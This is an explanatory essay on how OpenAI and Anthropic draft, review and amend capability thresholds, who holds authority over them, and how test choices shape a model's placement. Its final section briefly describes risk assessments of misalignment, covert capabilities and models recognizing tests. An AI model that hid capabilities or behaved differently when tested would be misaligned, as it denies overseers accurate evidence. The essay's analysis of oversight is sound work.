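# Who writes, reviews and revises a frontier AI company's capability classification

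## What a capability classification is, and which decisions it involves

A capability classification is a company's written set of levels or thresholds for how capable an AI model is, either in general or in one dangerous field such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, write these classifications for their own use and usually publish them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both do so. Some classifications only describe what models can do, while others require the company to add safeguards, restrict the release or stop development once it decides that a model has reached a certain level.

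One reason to write a scheme down is to plan ahead. Safeguards take time to build, so a company that waits for proof of danger will start late. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, commits the company to start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. OpenAI also wants the public, governments and other developers to be able to trust that it follows its policy, which is hard to check unless the policy is in writing. Companies now have a legal reason too, because California and the European Union have since come to expect large developers to document how they manage the gravest risks.

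### Three kinds of scheme

A progress scale tracks advances toward general or human-level AI and doesn't require safeguards at any level. One example is OpenAI's five levels from 2024, which run from chatbots to AI that can do the work of a whole organization. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* compared them to the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, but doubted that they settled much, since "human-level problem solving" may be as hard to define as artificial general intelligence (AGI) itself. This vagueness does limited harm as long as nothing depends on which level a model has reached.

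A risk threshold is a level of dangerous capability that triggers required safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry when it gives people with only a basic technical background meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools of 2021 did. OpenAI must then guard the model more closely during development, and may not release it until it has put safeguards against misuse in place.

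The third kind is a definition in a law or a contract, which the company cannot rewrite alone. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, defines severe risks to include the chance that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework sets a far higher threshold of thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The obvious example in a contract is the clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft that tied some of the two companies' rights to the arrival of AGI.

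A measure of general progress can also serve as a risk threshold. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal of 30 November 2026, OpenAI suggested that all leading developers adopt common capability thresholds and show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The main measure would be perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). A perplexity of 8 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among eight equally likely candidates, so lower is better. Perplexity tracks general ability rather than any particular danger, and it varies with the text that testers choose and how they split it into pieces. OpenAI would use it alongside other evaluations and concedes that applying the standards will take some judgment.

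### The documents at OpenAI and Anthropic

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's own policy on severe risks. The company issued the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), on 18 December 2023 and version 2 on 15 April 2025. Version 2 sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (AI's ability to speed up AI research). In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described this as a rewrite. Version 2 still appears to be the current text. On 1 September OpenAI was still linking to its announcement of that version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and its list of safety posts from 7 October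 to 9 November shows no successor.

OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May 2026 to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. OpenAI sorts capabilities into three tiers in each of these fields except manipulation, where it regards its approach as exploratory. The company describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and says the newer document applies parts of it to particular legal duties.

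Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) dates version 1.0 to 19 September 2023, version 2.0 to 15 October 2024 and version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite, to 24 February 2026. At the start of July 2026, the latest version it listed was 3.3, effective 26 May. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, the term "Responsible Scaling Policy", which assumes that developers will keep scaling, took hold before OpenAI coined "Preparedness Framework" to convey that a company must be ready for what its models become.

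### Five decisions

Governing a classification scheme involves at least five decisions, and a company can give each of them to different people. The decision that usually comes to mind is the verdict on a new model.

To define the levels, someone has to choose the dangerous fields and then write what a model must be able to do in each field to reach a given level. OpenAI sets thresholds for a field only if five criteria hold: the capability could plausibly lead to harm, OpenAI can measure the capability, the harm is severe, existing tools could not already cause it, and the harm is immediate or cannot be remedied.

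A definition such as "meaningful help to a novice" can't be run on a computer, so OpenAI's staff use automated tests as stand-ins. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the level. Staff can follow these tests with "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or trials in which experts try to draw out dangerous behavior. OpenAI's framework doesn't include a full list of the tests or the scores, so the company can change both without amending it. Anthropic's first policy specified placeholder tasks for testing autonomy, and the company replaced them without amending the policy. Anthropic later acknowledged that the text was ambiguous and that one could argue it should have made an amendment.

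Placement is the decision about whether a particular model has reached a level. Scores inform this decision, but OpenAI also relies on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including evidence on how sound the tests are. The decision also depends heavily on the burden of proof. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reported that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had concluded that Astra met the threshold. A company that acts when it cannot rule a level out imposes its safeguards earlier than one that waits until it concludes that the model has reached that level. Ruling a level out also becomes harder as models improve. Anthropic decided in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 fell below a threshold for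 automating AI research, but admitted that such assessments had become "more subjective than we would like".

The consequence is what the scheme requires once a model is at a level. OpenAI's rule for Critical models is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Whoever writes that specification has a large say in how long the halt lasts. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection has force, because the strictness of a duty to "sufficiently minimize" a risk depends on who judges what is sufficient.

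Amendment, the last of the five, changes the scheme itself, whether in a definition, any test the text prescribes, a consequence or the procedure. An amendment alters the rule for every later model, while a mistaken placement affects one.

### An invented model

Suppose a company has trained a model named Larch. The company's scheme places a model at Level 3 for cybersecurity when it can break into well-defended networks without human help. The company has divided the five decisions as follows.

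| Decision | What it settles for Larch | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the levels | What counts as Level 3 | Researchers draft, the board approves |
| Choosing the tests | Which practice networks, how many attempts, what pass mark | The head of the testing team |
| Placing the model | Whether Larch is at Level 3 | The safety group |
| Fixing the consequence | What must happen before release | The chief executive |
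| Amending the scheme | Whether the definition or the procedure may change | The chief executive proposes, the board approves |

Choices about testing can determine whether a model passes, even though the board looks strongest on paper because it approves both the definition and any amendment to it. The head of testing has chosen 50 practice networks and a pass mark of half. Suppose Larch has a 20 percent chance of breaking into any one of them on a single attempt, and that attempts are independent. With one attempt per network, it will break into about 10 of the 50, well short of the 25 it needs. With five attempts, its chance of at least one success on a given network is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent, so it will break into about 34 and pass easily. Changing the number of attempts therefore changes the evidence that reaches the safety group, even when the model and the board's definition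 stay the same.

The worry that tests may underestimate a model's ability is realistic. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, including best-of-N, in which testers take the best of several attempts. It judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

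Now suppose that the safety group places Larch at Level 3. If Level 3 bars release until outside reviewers have confirmed the safeguards, the placement delays the release by months. If the chief executive replaces that rule with a duty to monitor users after release, the same placement burdens the company very little, even though the board's definition is unchanged. Renaming Level 3 "Severe" would make no difference in either case. OpenAI's two documents show something similar. The wording of Tier 3 for cyber offense in the Frontier Governance Framework matches that of Critical in the Preparedness Framework almost exactly, yet Tier 3 does not trigger an automatic halt of development. Instead, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels.

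Definitions still matter, because a precise one limits which tests people can defend as fair measures of the capability. A safety group with the authority to look past the scores can also ask whether Larch meets the description, regardless of the pass mark. The more loosely a level is defined, the more power goes to the people who test for it and the people who decide what follows.

### Who takes part, and with what power

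The chief executive usually has the last word on releasing a model. A safety group, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, consists of senior staff who review test results and recommend what to do. The board of directors supervises the chief executive and, at OpenAI, handles these matters through a committee. A trust is outside the ordinary line of management and ownership. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, has no financial stake in the company and selects members of its board. Employees build and test the models and are often the first to learn of a problem. Investors fund the company, and some also have contractual rights.

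Calling any of these people "involved" in a scheme tells an outsider little, because involvement covers at least four powers. Drafting is writing the words of a level, test, consequence or amendment for others to accept, alter or refuse. Drafters may have no vote, but they decide which options the others see. Consultation is asking for views without giving those asked the power to block a decision. For instance, OpenAI's safety group may seek the opinion of independent experts, which then forms part of the evidence it considers.

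Approval is consent that a decision or amendment needs before it can take effect. Under version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy (April 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the company's choice of outside reviewers for its risk reports. Oversight is the power to be informed of a decision that others have made, to question it and, in some schemes, to reverse it. OpenAI presents material updates of its Frontier Governance Framework to a board committee "for oversight", but the framework does not require the committee's consent. A body that does nothing therefore blocks a change that needs its approval, but not one that is subject only to its oversight.

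## Drafting: who writes the levels

OpenAI's five levels of 2024 are an example of work that was almost entirely drafting. The levels had no safeguards attached, so the drafters had little to decide beyond the wording.

Executives and other senior leaders at OpenAI, whom Bloomberg did not name, put the levels together and considered them a work in progress. Bloomberg first reported this on 11 July 2024, and NDTV's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward Human-Level Problem Solving* carries its report. OpenAI presented the levels to staff at an all-hands meeting that Tuesday and planned to share them with investors and others outside the company. It also planned to gather feedback from employees, investors and the board, and might adjust the levels over time.

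Bloomberg also reproduced an OpenAI document with a one-line definition of each level, and Axios copied out the definitions. These don't quite match the descriptions in Bloomberg's article.

| Level | Name | OpenAI's document | Bloomberg's article |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | AI with conversational language | The conversational AI of mid-2024 |
| 2 | Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
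| 3 | Agents | Systems that can take actions | Can spend several days taking actions for a user |
| 4 | Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Can come up with new innovations |
| 5 | Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The same |

A system that helps an inventor would meet the document's definition of Level 4, while the article seems to require a system that does the inventing. A program that books one restaurant table would meet Level 3 if the test is taking an action, but not if the test is working for days. Differences of this size are normal in a draft, but they let whoever applies the scale choose between the readings.

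The same leaders made the first placement, telling staff at an all-hands meeting that OpenAI was at Level 1 and close to Level 2. They also demonstrated a research project with GPT-4, then the company's leading model, that OpenAI thought showed new skills approaching human reasoning. They offered to consult employees, investors and directors, but only after writing the levels themselves. Quartz also understood the plan as consultation, with the leaders free to change the levels after hearing the feedback.

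### What became of the five levels

Outside critics reviewed OpenAI's scale uninvited. On 12 July, Goldman (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that AGI, which OpenAI exists to build, appears nowhere on the scale. A reader cannot tell whether it arrives at Level 4, at Level 5 or at some later level that OpenAI had not listed. *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level* went further, arguing that the five are distinct applications, pathways or outcomes rather than levels. If that is right, a company could reach "Innovators" before "Agents", and we could learn little from the level numbers about how far the technology had come.

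OpenAI's leaders kept using the levels in public anyway. In September 2024, chief executive Sam Altman said that o1, the company's first reasoning model, had brought OpenAI to Level 2 and that Level 3 would follow fairly quickly. The company had not published a test for either level.

As of the end of November 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published an official version of the scale with tests or pass marks. There is also no public summary of the promised feedback from employees, investors or directors, no revised wording, and no notice that the company finished or dropped the exercise. OpenAI may well have collected comments in private, but outsiders cannot know whether they led to any changes in the wording.

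By November 2026 OpenAI was promoting a different measure, perplexity, as the basis for shared limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the main figures, which are logarithms of perplexity. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. If Pachocki used natural logarithms, as is usual, a model scoring 0.99 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely candidates, and a model scoring 0.8 as if it were choosing among 2.2.

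The perplexity proposal has a named drafter and numbers, so critics could make specific objections. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score does not prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief said that scores from different companies are not directly comparable. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the disclosure but noted that the measure covers only pretraining, the first stage of building a model. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together despite almost three years of progress between them. Nobody could have made that objection to the five levels, because OpenAI never attached data to them.

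Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in a post on 30 November, but they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

### Three schemes with other origins

In November 2023, eight researchers, including Meredith Ringel Morris and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, published *Levels of AGI*. Their scale grades performance as Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso or Superhuman, and treats breadth of ability separately. A Competent system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert system reaches the 90th percentile and a Virtuoso system the 99th. The researchers judged that no general system had yet passed Emerging.

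The paper states a criterion but does not supply a finished test. It leaves open which adults count as skilled and which tasks belong in the comparison, and any researcher can raise these questions in print with the eight people who wrote it. They had a competing interest because they worked for Google DeepMind, one of OpenAI's main competitors. But they were writing as researchers, and the company took on no duty by publishing their scale.

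By contrast, OpenAI (2023) published its risk thresholds in the first Preparedness Framework, which carried the company's name and listed no individual drafters. The framework made OpenAI's Preparedness team, announced two months earlier under the MIT professor Aleksander Madry, responsible for the technical work and for maintaining the document. The team had to check that the distinctions between risk levels still made sense as models improved, suggest changes where they did not, and argue for new categories of risk as these emerged.

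If the Preparedness team or any other team thought the framework needed a change, it had to write the new text and summarize the evidence for and against it. The proposal then went to the Safety Advisory Group, and on to the company's leadership for a decision. Requiring contrary evidence was a modest safeguard against one-sided drafts. Because any team could propose text, the official drafters did not, at least on paper, control which amendments the leadership saw.

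OpenAI also published a reason for each threshold. It set the High threshold for cybersecurity at finding and exploiting valuable flaws in well-defended systems. OpenAI reasoned that such exploits are scarce and easy to use, so a model that could produce them would remove a bottleneck for attackers at many skill levels. A security specialist can therefore dispute the threshold without knowing anything about OpenAI's models. The company called its estimates of the levels from Medium upward "speculative". The framework left the details of testing to a separate scorecard and included only an illustrative template for it.

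Outsiders helped shape Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. Its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, are loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic credited ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR that tests models for dangerous abilities, with originating the broader idea of a responsible scaling policy, which inspired Anthropic's own. It also thanked the group for its help with the evaluations of autonomous capabilities.

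ARC Evals had an indirect tie to Anthropic. It was then part of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, was also one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic committed to consulting the Trust before changing the policy. This doesn't show that the advice was lenient, but it does mean that only a small circle of people could comment early.

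Anthropic's drafters described ASL-2, where they placed the models of the time, and ASL-3, for models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomy. They left ASL-4 undefined because it was too far from existing systems, but promised to write its safeguards before any model reached ASL-3. Waiting meant they would know more when they wrote the definition, but they would also be writing it when a strict one would soon burden the company.

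| Scheme | Drafters | Who could criticize | Published criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's five levels (2024) | Unnamed executives and senior leaders | Employees, investors and directors by invitation, outsiders through press reports | Short definitions, no tests |
| *Levels of AGI* (2023) | Eight named researchers | Any researcher, in print | Percentiles of skilled adults, no finished test |
| First Preparedness Framework (2023) | OpenAI, with upkeep by its Preparedness team | Any team at OpenAI, and the public after release | Definitions with reasons, test details left to a scorecard |
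| First Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) | Anthropic, with help from ARC Evals | ARC Evals during drafting, and the public after release | Definitions and some tests up to ASL-3 |

### Interest against expertise

Insiders wrote, or at least finished, all of these documents. The obvious objection is that people with a stake in the result will bias the levels.

1. More than one wording of a level is defensible, and the drafters choose among them.
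2. The drafters stand to gain or lose by the choice.
3. People in that position tend, often without noticing, to find the convenient wording the more reasonable one.
4. Nobody later in the process corrects the tilt.
5. Therefore the levels will lean toward the drafters' interests.

The first premise is hard to deny, because OpenAI's two descriptions of Level 4 differ over whether the machine or the person does the inventing, and either would be a reasonable definition.

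The second is also true, although some of the interests involved conflict. Goldman noted that, under OpenAI's structure in 2024, its board decided when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licenses did not extend to such a system. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to declare AGI early. She also suggested reasons for caution, since the term might frighten people and a company "on the verge of Level 2" looks neither behind its rivals nor alarmingly far ahead of them. This is conjecture, as she cites nobody inside OpenAI on the drafters' motives. If she is right about the incentives, though, they favor a vague threshold more than a high or low one, because the company can later interpret a vague one either way.

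For a risk threshold the direction is clearer. A company whose model crosses the line must pay for safeguards and may have to delay a release, so the convenient line is a high one. (Some safety staff may have the opposite bias, since a stricter scheme gives them more to do and more say.)

The third premise is plausible about people in general, but these cases supply the least evidence for it. No earlier draft of the five levels has surfaced with a stricter test that someone later removed. The fourth premise depends partly on who reviews and approves a draft. Publication can also lead to some corrections, as the quick objections to perplexity suggest, but only when drafters publish something specific enough to be wrong.

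Defenders of insider drafting reply that nobody else knows the systems well enough to write usable levels. A threshold has to describe models that the public hasn't seen yet, and the company holds the evidence about them. Pachocki's essay gives the example of OpenAI, which had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year. After an upgrade to a model that scored about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began appearing one after another in a single internal chat thread. An outsider drafting a threshold for mathematical research that month would not have known that this had happened or what the model had scored.

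This reply is strong for tests and scores but weaker for definitions. Defining a dangerous cyberattack requires knowledge of networks, exploits and the people who buy them, and many specialists outside AI companies know more about these than the companies do. ARC Evals' contribution to Anthropic's policy suggests that outsiders can help with the tests too, if a company lets them. Insiders also have limited foresight. Pachocki conceded that it was not obvious in advance that particular abilities would appear at particular scores. He expects more abilities to emerge between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. The reply therefore gives good reason to include insiders among the drafters, but little reason to exclude everyone else.

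### "Reasoners" and "Critical" compared

Two of OpenAI's own definitions allow a rough test of both arguments. Suppose a model solves nine in ten graduate physics problems but regularly fails a simple puzzle about rearranging furniture. Under the one-line definition of a Reasoner, "human-level problem-solving", one honest judge could classify the model as a Reasoner because of the physics, and another could disagree because of the puzzle. The longer description hardly helps. It combines "basic" tasks with a doctorate-level comparison, and a chemist with a doctorate may be no better than anyone else at a basic problem in tax law. Neither definition specifies a set of tasks or a pass rate, so the two judges cannot agree on an experiment that would settle their dispute.

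A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the first Preparedness Framework if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with tools but without human intervention, it can find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels, across all software projects". A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. The second condition is that, given only a general goal, the model can devise and carry out a novel attack on well-defended targets from start to finish.

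A model that breaks a leading web browser, a phone operating system and a hospital's record system, but fails on one obscure accounting package, does not meet the first condition read literally, because the condition says "all". It might meet the second, which the judges can test by giving the model a goal and a defended practice network and watching what it does. That test gives them a result to assess, though they may still argue over whether the attack was novel.

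Both definitions came from inside OpenAI, within seven months of each other, so access to inside knowledge can't explain why one is so much more usable. A crude version of the interest argument, that drafters write vaguely wherever precision might cost them money, doesn't explain it either. If that were true, we would expect the vaguer wording in the threshold that can stop development, but it appears in the scale that requires nothing.

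The likelier explanation is that the two serve different purposes. OpenAI's staff have to be able to apply a threshold that triggers safeguards, while a list of evocative names works well enough for describing progress to employees and investors. But this compares only two cases, and it doesn't clear the drafters of the Critical threshold. A precise threshold can still be very high, and "all software projects" is about as high as one can be. OpenAI narrowed the phrase to many hardened, critical real-world systems in the framework's second version. In September 2026 it decided that its Astra model met the revised definition, so the threshold has not proved out of reach.

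### The dispute over the preparedness team

Wording this specific goes out of date, so somebody has to maintain it. OpenAI's first framework gave the job to the Preparedness team, whose leadership has changed several times. In April 2025 the company's senior official for catastrophic risk stepped down. OpenAI released the second version of the framework shortly after *Obsolete*, which published *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, asked the company for comment. Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic in February 2026 to lead the team, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

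In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Dent (2026) relayed the report in *OpenAI Reportedly Disbanded Its Preparedness Team As Part Of A 'Streamlining' Process*, describing the move as part of a wider restructuring. According to the newspaper, the work continued, but senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for separate subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity. Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. Brockman defended the change as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", a remark CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes from the newspaper.

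"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web. The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. OpenAI gave the same statement to a second outlet (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). Constantin added the denial to her article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), on 18 August. By then, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. Constantin conceded that she should have sought OpenAI's comment before publishing. She also noted that the two sides agree on the arrangement, with senior people responsible for separate fields, and that OpenAI had not previously named the executive above them.

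The disagreement, then, is over whether a team still exists around those people. If the Financial Times is right, a cyber specialist can still redraft the cyber thresholds, and may do it better by working close to the engineers who build the models, but the group responsible for the whole document no longer exists. The work of noticing dangers that belong to no existing field, or asking whether Critical in biology is as severe as Critical in cybersecurity, would now fall to Jain, the Safety Advisory Group or nobody in particular. Specialists may also be less independent inside a product or research team, where they may answer to people whose launch depends on the wording.

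If OpenAI is right, the team still exists and its leaders report to one executive. That is a reasonable structure for maintaining a scheme, and making one person responsible for all three fields would address much of the concern about gaps between them. But the statement covers who leads research in each field, not who maintains the framework's text or whether the team still has the drafting duties it received in 2023.

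On either account, OpenAI's executives can reorganize the drafters whenever they like. The first framework protected a team's right to propose amendments but did not protect the team from being reorganized. The timing matters because OpenAI announced in the same month that it would revise the framework, and it has not said publicly who is writing the new text.

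## Review and final decision among executives

Once drafters at OpenAI or Anthropic have defined a capability level, senior staff judge whether a given model has reached it. Some of them can only advise the people who decide. If an advisory group thinks a model is too dangerous to release and the chief executive disagrees, the company may release it anyway. When the advisers and the decision-makers agree, an outsider can't tell which of them had the power to decide.

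Advisers can still have a lot of influence. A chief executive without time to read hundreds of pages of test results will usually accept a summary from people who have read them, and one who rejects written advice creates a record that may look bad after an accident. How much this restrains the chief executive depends on who picks the advisers and whether the chief executive has to wait for their advice before deciding.

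### From test results to a release at OpenAI

Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI first decides whether a product update needs a full review. The framework applies to any new or changed deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless an earlier report on safeguards already covers the risk. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and agents that only its own staff use if they are a substantial advance. OpenAI can also review an old model again if it changes the terms of access, for example by publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make it up). The Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision in doubtful cases.

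Staff then run the automated tests and put the results into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that should affect how the group interprets them. In 2023, OpenAI assigned its Preparedness team to report regularly to the group with the latest evidence and recommended changes. The 2025 version doesn't name an author for the Capabilities Report, which is a significant omission because the author chooses which caveats the group sees.

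After reviewing the report, the group can determine that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend the matching safeguards. If it needs more evidence, it can recommend a deep dive, which may include any work the group asks for. It can also conclude that the model is below the threshold and recommend no further action, but OpenAI describes this option only for models whose automated scores stayed below the indicative thresholds. On a strict reading, the group cannot dismiss a high score without further study. But OpenAI lists these as steps the group "can" take, so a group that wanted to explain away a high score might be able to.

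When a model has crossed a threshold, staff compile a second document, the Safeguards Report. It describes the ways the model could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the remaining risk. The group considers this report together with the capability findings and the baseline risk from comparable models released by other developers. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a different kind of release.

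OpenAI wants the safety group's requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. Any good reviewer would try to do this, but OpenAI is also asking the group to consider disruption to the business, which the company's leadership is unlikely to overlook anyway.

All the recommendations go to OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk.

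It is less clear who has the final say on a model's classification alone. In the main text, the group "determines" whether a model has crossed a threshold, but in an appendix, leadership makes "all final decisions". One possible reading is that the group decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and leadership decides what to do about it. A chief executive could then release a model against the group's advice, but could not relabel it as below High. The other reading is that leadership can overturn the group's finding too. This fits the appendix better, since the group's role there is to assess and recommend, and "all final decisions" has no stated exceptions. The question matters most at Critical, where the classification itself triggers a halt in development. When OpenAI placed Astra there in September 2026, it announced the finding as something "we now believe", which fits either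 reading.

### Who appoints the advisers

OpenAI has described the group's membership in slightly different ways. In an update for the Paris summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) called it a cross-functional body that evaluates risk levels, thresholds and mitigation strategies. Two months later, OpenAI described it as a group of "OpenAI leaders" in the framework and as "internal safety leaders" in the accompanying announcement. A group of safety specialists would probably see a release differently from one that included heads of product or sales, but the framework doesn't list the members or their departments. The only person named at the time was Agarwal, a colleague who had been leading the group, according to a spokesperson (*Obsolete*, *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*).

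OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and the chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew, and OpenAI expects the chair to rotate. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so the chair can apparently overrule the majority.

OpenAI says the short terms bring in fresh perspectives while reappointments preserve experience. But a member who wants to stay also depends each year on the person whose plans the group reviews. Members may still say things leadership doesn't want to hear, because people on such bodies often care more about their reputation among fellow specialists than about the appointment. However, the framework doesn't protect members who annoy the chief executive, and no rule limits leadership's power to replace them.

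Leadership can also make decisions without the group's participation. OpenAI says the group does not have the ability to "filibuster". A chief executive who expects unwelcome advice can therefore decide before it arrives instead of having to overrule it. Leadership can act without the group at any time, and the framework has a separate fast track for emergencies, in which the group handles a report urgently and its chair coordinates with leadership.

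The group has some power of its own. Besides ruling on scope, it approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm and which OpenAI uses to set its thresholds. If the group approves a threat model in which amateurs cause an epidemic with a chatbot's help, a High placement in biology becomes more likely long before anyone tests a particular model. These early decisions get little publicity and may be the group's most influential, but they are of limited use against a leadership determined to release a particular model.

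OpenAI has recently added more points of review. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its post of 18 November, describes three stages: research in closed environments, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. According to the post, OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under the framework the group receives a Capabilities Report on every covered model before deployment. The "may" could be loose wording, or could mean that other staff now conduct most reviews and bring in the group for selected ones. The group's role could also change when OpenAI finishes revising the framework.

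### One amendment in two documents

Suppose a specialist at OpenAI thinks the Critical threshold for cybersecurity is too vague because it requires a model to find and develop working exploits in "many" hardened critical systems. The specialist wants to replace "many" with "at least five". The Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's document for regulators, uses the same phrase in Tier 3 for cyber offense, so both documents would need the change.

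Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed amendment and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides, as it would on a release. Any team could propose an amendment under the 2023 version. The 2025 version has no rule about who may do so, though perhaps any team still can.

The specialist has no formal right to propose the same change to the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI reserves that right for the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. (It is unclear who holds the Preparedness post after the disputed reorganization of July 2026.) If one of them proposes it, OpenAI's legal function runs the process with other relevant staff and decides what to update. Material updates then go to two boards for oversight,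 and OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days. Although these rules are headed "Update and approval process", OpenAI doesn't say who approves updates, but it is presumably executive leadership.

The specialist could therefore get only one of the two documents changed. If leadership accepts "at least five" while the lawyers see no need to change Tier 3, a model that breaks six hardened systems would be at Critical, but someone could still argue that six is not "many" and that the model is below Tier 3. The documents could also diverge if new guidance from European regulators led the general counsel to propose a stricter Tier 3. That proposal could go through without the Safety Advisory Group, whose review is not required for the document that contains Tier 3.

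A lasting contradiction is unlikely, because OpenAI commits to keeping the Frontier Governance Framework up to date with its policies and procedures under the two laws. A lag is more plausible, since OpenAI only has to assess the framework every 12 months.

The two processes also put different people in charge of the wording. Safety staff will mostly check whether a threshold matches the danger, while lawyers will mostly check whether the document satisfies the law. Lawyers also have reason to avoid precise commitments in a text that regulators will read. It would be easy to show that OpenAI had broken a commitment worded as "at least five", which may appeal to the Safety Advisory Group but worry the general counsel.

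### Anthropic's two signatories

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no standing advisory group. Under version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, decisions rest mainly on the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The report covers all of Anthropic's released models and some internal ones that pose much greater risks than earlier models.

Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report. Anthropic then asks other staff for comments, particularly on weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and usually consults trusted outsiders. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on the resulting plans for development or deployment. Afterward they must send their decision,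 the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The two executives have to judge a long argument rather than a set of scores. The section on misalignment (roughly, models acting on aims their developers did not intend) in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is about 60 pages long. Its case rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the evidence. Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed the assessment, and the section includes that review. A signatory who doubts one of the claims needs the time and expertise to explain why, and the experts who drafted the report will usually know more about the subject.

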